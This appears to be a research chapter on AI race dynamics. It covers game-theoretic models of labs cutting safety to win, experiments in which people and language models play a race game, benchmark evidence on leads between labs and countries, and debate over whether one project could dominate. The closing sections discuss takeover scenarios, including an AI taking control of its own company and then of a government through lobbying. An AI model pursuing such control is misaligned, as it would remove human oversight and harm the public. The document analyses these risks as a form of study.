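So far, we have assumed that each project spends a fixed share of its resources on research. Real projects choose that share, as well as how much to spend on making their systems safe. A project that fears losing may cut its testing, rush a release or move chips from serving customers to research. In most formal models of this choice, having more rivals leads to faster development and greater danger. This result can depend on what the rivals know about each other, how dangerous the technology is and who suffers when it goes wrong.

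### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

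μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which rarely makes up for low capability. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the others keep theirs.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so the team doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

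Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra disaster risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

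*se ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (en)*

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so its own recklessness seldom causes a disaster, but a small cut in safety improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the number of teams, n. But a merger that produces rival national projects might raise enmity, e, which is also in the formula. For example, if μ is 1, merging five firms with an enmity of 0.4 into two national projects with an enmity of 1 would leave the product en at 2 and the risk at 50%.

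### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The most capable team still wins. Strong teams expect to win without taking risks, so only weak ones cut safety. A team with capability c is completely safe if c is at least K = en − e + 1, and otherwise chooses a safety level of c/K.

If μ is at least K, the risk of disaster is

*(K ÷ μ)ⁿ × 1 ÷ (n + 1)*

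The first part is the chance that every team, and therefore the winner, has a capability below K. The second is the average risk the winner takes when that happens.

Here extra teams can make the race safer. For example, when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, K is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. With two teams, the winner's capability falls below K 14% of the time, and the winner then takes an average risk of one in three, so the overall risk is about 4.7%. With five teams, the winner's capability falls below K 24% of the time, but the average risk is then one in six, so the overall risk is about 4.0%.

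Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. At a μ of 4, having more teams lowers the risk mainly because the winner cuts safety by less, since the best of five teams usually falls only a little short of K. At a μ of 6, the winner is also less likely to cut safety at all. When capability matters less, with μ below about 3.8, five teams are more dangerous than two. At a μ of 2, the risk is 44% with five teams and 19% with two.

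If every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second-best team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of a safe win's value that a team loses when a rival wins instead. The second team gains nothing by overtaking if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Extra teams raise the risk because they make a small lead more likely.

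| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | μ = 1, e = 1: five teams | μ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | μ = 4, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

In this model, a public breakthrough may therefore do harm both by attracting new teams and by revealing to existing teams how close they are to the leader. But the model is very simple. Teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and only the first AI matters.

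### Moving a fixed pool from safety to speed

Each extra team in that model brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the case where more firms share the same resources. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. They find that dividing a fixed pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so the field goes faster and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

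For example, suppose two firms have 50 units of resources each and spend 40% on speed, for a total of 40 units. If the same 100 units are split among five firms that each spend 75% on speed, the total rises to 75, although each firm's spending on speed falls from 20 units to 15. Competition can thus speed up the field even when each project has fewer resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as saying they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

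A made-up example shows how this can happen. The firms are equally likely to win, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe. With two firms and a 20% risk of catastrophe, each expects to gain 30 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50). With five firms and a 40% risk, each expects to lose 8 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50). If one of the five withdrew and the risk fell to 35%, it would expect to lose 17.5. So it stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

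Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety. A surge of investment would then be less dangerous if it went to a few existing projects than if it also paid for many new ones.

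### How much faster do racing labs go?

Gan tries to quantify the pressure to race with a model in which labs choose what share of their compute goes to research on more capable systems. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is less likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

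When the three labs race, they use 50% of their compute for capability research, take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

The difference comes from how much risk reduction each lab requires to wait another month. Under the common rule, the month must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks along the way, by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.075 comes from competition for the prize, 0.005 from each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the other two, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience.

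The 75% risk and the 18 months are both inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan set the research share at 50%, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the labs chose that share. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain racing at that speed, and what would happen without that competition.

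The 69-month figure also depends on these inputs. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule would allow 0.72% of compute for research, and the takeoff would last about 48 months under Gan's formula. The rule also leaves out what the public would lose by waiting for better AI. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months, with a 47% risk.

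If the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, adding labs increases the pressure on each one, because each produces a smaller part of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. The last column of the table uses Gan's alternative assumption that each lab adds the same hazard regardless of how many labs there are.

| Labs | Hazard cut a racing lab demands per month | Share of compute for research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Cut demanded if hazard is fixed per lab |
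|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 0.075 |

When the hazard per lab is held fixed, the pressure to go faster peaks at three labs and then declines, because each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize. A fourth or fifth lab may therefore make the others slow down. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested, because something can go wrong in more places.

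Gan differs from Bueno de Mesquita's team on what one cautious developer can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main case, when one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

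In Gan's model, the pressure to race would disappear if each lab's capability research spilled over completely to the others. If all labs published that research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs don't share their research this fully, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

### When might rivals slow down unaided?

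Labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the better system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

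In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows, with α larger than β. A firm that races moves faster by 1 − g than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. If only one slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two differences in growth with the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the changing risk the firms actually face.

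With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing together to slowing down together, so they can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, either a safe pace or permanent racing can last. Both firms would be better off going slowly, but each will race if it expects the other to.

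In the cautious pattern, the leader waits while its rival catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The rival doesn't have to slow down first. But if safety is already far behind, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting. Faster safety research makes caution easier to sustain, partly because a firm gives up less by moving at the pace of safety.

Firms find it harder to be cautious when rivals can hide their progress. Suppose safety advances half as fast as development can at full speed, and firms are expected to slow down to match it. If rivals see a new system only six months after it is built, a firm that secretly goes at full speed can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten this delay.

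Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so a firm that speeds up expects its rival to do the same. Openness about progress is probably more useful when projects have time to react. In a very short takeoff, they may learn only that the race is close. Neither study shows how this works with many projects, since Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two.

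Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. But its release also shows everyone whether its system is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the rival learns something about its own. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to take the risk.

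Choi and colleagues find that, for a given advantage from releasing early, rivals release too soon when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low. When that chance is higher, they wait too long compared with what would maximise their joint profit. When it is higher still, no firm releases early, with or without competition. Rivals are more likely to rush when their systems are similar, because a firm whose own system is safe then has more reason to expect that its rival's is safe too, which makes an early lead more valuable. This matters for language models, which many developers build in much the same way.

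The model assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than an AI that escapes its developer's control. The model is also about releases, but a firm that delays a release can keep improving its system in private.

### People and language models in the same race

All of these results depend on assumptions about how rivals will behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

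Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything. Their chance of doing so was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

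Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. People did choose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had just done so, after allowing for the player's own choices and position. But in another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect of the opponent's last move was smaller and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have had two players inclined to take risks.

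The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this relationship was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the relationship seems to have disappeared or reversed.

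Everyone in the experiment also had one rival, so the experiment can show how people behave within a race, but not whether they would have been safer alone or more reckless against four opponents. The player who took a risk bore the danger, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no say. The participants, 44% of whom were from South Africa, did not run AI companies.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

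| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied much more than the copies of most models did. Changing the instructions to describe the company's head as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

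Pham and colleagues varied the number of rivals in 180 races between copies of two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the Unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady rise that the simplest theoretical models predict. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

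The models may also not have understood the game. The researchers examined this most closely in an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are better evidence about how models respond to prompts than about how AI companies respond to rivals.

### Can rivals compete on safety?

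None of the racing models lets a project win customers by being safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety only lowers a team's score. In Fudenberg and Koh's, profits depend on capability until a disaster happens, and in Gan's, the labs' objective excludes customers' spending. But businesses have good reason to prefer an AI system that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. A project with a reputation for safety could earn more, spend the extra money on chips and attract researchers who care about safety.

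A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project recovers a fraction, v, of the speed it gives up for safety, because safety brings in customers. Its score becomes c − (1 − v)s, and when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses

*s = μ ÷ (en(1 − v))*

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e at 1 and half the lost speed recovered, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five.

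The size of v depends on what customers can see and what they would pay for. They notice when a system makes costly mistakes, and they can switch to a competitor. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hit them even if they bought from the safest company. Many of the worst dangers could also arise inside a project before it sells anything. Competition on safety is therefore likely to improve ordinary products more than it reduces the risks in these models.

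Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would strengthen their incentive to prevent it. Choi and colleagues find that liability can align firms' joint interests with the public's, but it doesn't stop each firm from rushing to beat the other. Requiring more safety work can also reduce risk less than it first appears to. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

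### The calls to slow down

Developers have had several chances to slow down together. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By September 2024, according to Choi and colleagues, 33,707 people had signed it, but no leading developer had agreed to the pause.

In September 2026 the call to slow down came from a developer, Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh report that the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, meant to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, soon won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Their agreement suggests that they may see themselves in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each developer would rather go slowly if the others did too.

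A developer's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down, because support is easy until somebody has to give up a lead. UChicago Harris points out that companies may want common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a developer can sincerely ask for regulation and still race until it arrives. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

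The White House Accord, which six companies signed that month, covers safety controls but not how fast the companies move, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In that model, a voluntary promise about speed would also fail, because every lab would gain by breaking it.

Outsiders can't tell from capital spending whether developers have slowed down. In Gan's model, the stock of chips keeps growing even under the common rule, and more of them are used to serve customers. A fall in the share of compute going to capability research would be better evidence of a slowdown, but outsiders would need access to the companies' records to see it.

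A short pause by a developer whose own system had become hard to control would be little evidence about racing, because the developer would have reason to stop training it even without rivals. It would count against the more pessimistic models if the developer stayed paused while a rival overtook it, or if its rivals slowed down in return. Gan's model predicts that rivals would only partly match the slowdown, and Bueno de Mesquita's team expects a stronger response if the commitment is credible.

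## Would one project still pull far enough ahead to dominate?

A race with many entrants can still end with one project in control if it finishes far enough ahead. Bostrom expects the outcome to depend on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff.

In Bostrom's historical examples, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A takeoff shorter than that lead favours a single winner. A somewhat longer takeoff may do so too if progress keeps accelerating, because a project that starts its takeoff slightly late could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

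### What a head start is worth

Suppose two projects improve along the same path, one some time after the other, and their capability on some measure doubles at regular intervals. Then

*leader's score ÷ follower's score = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)*

A two-month lead puts a project ahead of its rivals by a factor of 1.4 on a measure that doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 20 if the measure doubles every two weeks.

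| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Two months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 128 times | about 38,000 times |

These figures assume that the follower repeats everything the leader did after a fixed delay, including every acceleration. That makes sense if each project's own AI speeds it up, because the follower doesn't have equally good AI until it catches up. But the acceleration might come from something both projects get at once, such as a published method or a better chip. If both switch from doubling every four months to doubling every two weeks on the same day, the leader stays 1.4 times ahead, but its lead in time shrinks from two months to one week.

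A high ratio also doesn't by itself give a project the power to dominate. A system that scores 20 times higher might do 20 times as much research, or it might only complete longer programming tasks. Winning a war also takes factories, weapons and people, and a score that doubles every two weeks doesn't make those grow as fast. Grace adds that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because many customers might control the copies. She considers that the usual outcome for a new technology.

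### Can one project outproduce the rest of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small project could ever open such a gap. In his view, intelligence is skill at many separate mental tasks, so a system improves by accumulating thousands of good components, most of which others will invent. A project that keeps its own inventions secret also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, is sceptical that a single brilliant design would let a project pull ahead anyway. Grace quotes him as writing that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices.

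The transformer fits poorly with that last claim, since nearly every leading language model now uses it. But it supports the rest of Hanson's argument, because Google published the design and its rivals built their businesses on it.

Paul Christiano made a similar case in a guest note for Grace's reading group. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will normally sell or lease its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this was conceivable but unlikely.

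That figure depends heavily on the project's size. A project with $1 billion would need a 10,000-fold gain to match $10 trillion of ordinary spending. One with $200 billion a year, a little less than Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, would need only a 50-fold gain. Nobody has shown a 50-fold gain either, and the project's rivals would be large too. But the argument that a small team could not overtake the world is weaker when applied to a company that already buys a noticeable share of the world's chips.

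One member of the reading group objected that a project might dominate without outproducing the whole economy, either by overpowering the armies of the northern hemisphere or by stealing wealth faster than others create it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in equipment and people. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

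### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

Christiano said that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this picture but argued against the usual conclusion drawn from it. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

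He began with the past 300 years. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies adopted iron-hulled steamships. He estimated that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. So a great power with a 30-year lead could probably have conquered everyone else. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about three and a half months and three years.

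The historical step in the argument is weaker than it looks. An army sent back to 1910 would have trouble finding enough fuel for its tanks. The 30-year figure is also based on great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world's wealth. A company that starts with a thousandth of it would presumably need a longer lead.

Kokotajlo answered the objection that no project can outproduce the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all public ideas plus the ones it has kept secret. If there are 1,000 public ideas, a leader with 100 secret ones can use 1,100, while the second project, with 50 secret ones, can use 1,050. The leader stays ahead even if all the other projects together find ten times as many ideas as it does, as long as they publish those ideas or keep them from one another.

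The leader must also keep its secrets and cover its costs. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the speed of research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo also noted that companies can go years without a profit, as DeepMind did while losing about $1 billion a year. Christiano doubted that a project could keep this up in a fast-growing economy, because one that sold its technology would soon have far more money for computers than one that relied on investors.

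Kokotajlo later explained what he called a big mistake in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage". He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the leader is 50 ideas ahead. If the second project gains access to 100 new ideas a year, counting public ones, it needs six months to reach the leader's present position. If everything speeds up tenfold, the second project gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need to be 500 ideas ahead.

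The more widely the world shares the work of the takeoff, the harder it is for one project to stay far ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

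He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough to dominate, and that leads this size are fairly common. But he no longer believes the leader could easily keep one while everything accelerates. He makes an exception for a takeoff in which one company does a large part of the work. He thinks it would probably be enough for a company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

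The correction may also go too far. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." If a project's 50 secret ideas include a way to disable every rival's computers, it could dominate even though a rival would have found the same ideas 18 days later. But an 18-day lead would matter little if dominance requires years of building factories and weapons.

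### How large are the leads today?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median leader stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

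A model that spends seven weeks in first place isn't necessarily seven weeks ahead of its rivals. It can stay first for a year by a tiny margin if nobody releases a better one, or hold a huge lead for a few days before its own developer replaces it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later, so its best model changed without a change of developer.

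The size of a lead is easier to judge from the scores. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released a week earlier, scored 156.3, a gap of more than four months. Less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0, reducing the gap to about a week of progress.

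Even that one-week gap may not be real, since the error range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 158 to 170 and the range for Fable 5 is almost identical. The leading American developers are probably close together, but the measured gap between any two depends a lot on which one has released a model recently.

Public scores can also miss models that a company has not yet released. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In the last weeks before that release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best public score among reasoning models, although o3 scored higher once it came out. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so it's hard to tell which company was ahead in March. If a developer kept its best system for its own research, outsiders might see a close contest while the true gap was growing.

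### The gap between countries

The gap between the United States and China is larger and has lasted longer. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The gap seemed to narrow in the first half of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. At a steady 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months to gain. The two figures can differ because scores rise in jumps, so these estimates are approximate.

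In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap with the US in October at about 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. On Epoch's index, 3% of the top score in mid-2026 would be almost 5 points, or about four months.

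Later evidence suggests that the gap has widened again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report that put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. It reported in November 2026 that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of that difference came from newly added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

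A lead of six to nine months falls within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo originally thought would be enough, but his figure applies to a world in which technology advances far faster than it does now. American developers would have to keep their lead through that acceleration, an assumption he later withdrew. They also compete with one another, so a seven-month lead for the country doesn't give any one company a seven-month lead over its nearest rival.

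### Is automated research widening the gaps?

AI that helps with research could let the leading project pull away, because the leader gets to use its best system first. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a rival's older system makes its research 1.3 times as fast. After a year, the leader has done the equivalent of 18 months of unaided research and the rival 15.6. The rival would need almost two more months to reach the point the leader had reached by the end of that year. If the leader's extra progress then made its AI still more helpful, the gap would grow faster each year.

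So far, the overall pace of AI progress shows little sign of accelerating. Epoch AI describes the rise in the best score on an index of AI tests since September 2024 as linear, while AI was taking over more and more of the programming inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the recent boost to research from better AI is smaller than progress would need to keep accelerating on its own. That boost is growing, however, and the linear trend could hide an acceleration in abilities that the tests don't measure.

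China's falling behind in late 2026 is weak evidence that automated research was the cause, because it has simpler explanations. At a conference in Beijing in January, Chinese executives said that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as theirs, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, saw a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Since then, the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

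Comparing American companies with similar numbers of chips would be more informative. If automated research were pulling one of them ahead, its models' lead over its rivals' should grow with each release. The scores from the first half of 2026 don't show that, since the margin between OpenAI and Anthropic grew and then almost vanished.

### Imitation, theft and staff moves

A project's lead lasts only until rivals can copy it. The cheapest way to copy a language model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of advanced American models. Several leading Chinese companies reject the claim that their progress depends on distillation.

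American developers now try harder to detect distillation, and they hide much of the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these obstacles. If they slow Chinese progress, distillation must have mattered a good deal, but the chip rules tightened at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Distillation requires access to the model, so a project that kept its best system to itself would be safe from it but would give up the income from customers.

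Theft can remove a lead much faster, because a thief who copies the weights of the leader's best model has, for the moment, an equally capable system. Forethought therefore suggests that governments should discount a lead for the chance of theft. For example, if a country is seven months ahead but there is a 30% chance that theft will cut this to one month, its expected lead is 5.2 months (0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1).

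Someone who steals the leader's model weights doesn't get its chips or its staff's experience, and the leader keeps improving while the thief learns to use the weights. If takeoff lasts a few months, even a successful theft might come too late to help. Similarly, Bostrom argues that rivals in general may need months to switch to the leader's approach, even if they can watch it closely.

Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge with them, but more of it probably moves between American companies than from the United States to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Some of the others may still have a large influence. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both came back from the United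 States. But Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments, so they have difficulty attracting more researchers.

Qian also writes that American and Chinese developers do their first stage of training on largely the same material from the internet, but that more and more of the improvement comes from later stages, which need specialised data and practice problems that companies make or buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these stages used 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects that they will use 55% by late 2026. These data and problems are easier to keep secret than the text of the web, so spillover may slow even without new security measures.

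### From a lead to control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on unfinished work, suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without planning to. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage their AI. It would then decide what happened next, even if it chose to hand power back. Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast the takeoff is, how long it lasts, and how much of it the project can carry out without outside help.

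The last condition is hard to meet today. The earlier figures on spending and suppliers showed that even the richest developers depend on a few makers of chips, memory and packaging, most of them abroad. A project that needs new chips every month can't defy the countries that make them.

Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in control, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government's own project doesn't face that restraint, but other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they received the model's weights. Those threats would be less effective against a group of countries that controlled the whole supply chain.

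Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, rather than fighting it. The company's own AI would already have taken control of the company, and AI would make the lobbying and activism much more effective. Small groups have gained control of large ones many times in history.

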